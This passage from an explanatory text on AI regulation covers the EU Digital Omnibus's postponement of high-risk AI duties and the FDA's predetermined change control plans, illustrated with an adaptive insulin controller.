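These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. Under its guidance, first finalised in December 2024, the maker should describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission for each one. For an insulin controller that learns from its wearer, the maker would have to specify in advance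 how the dosing may change and what test each new version must pass.
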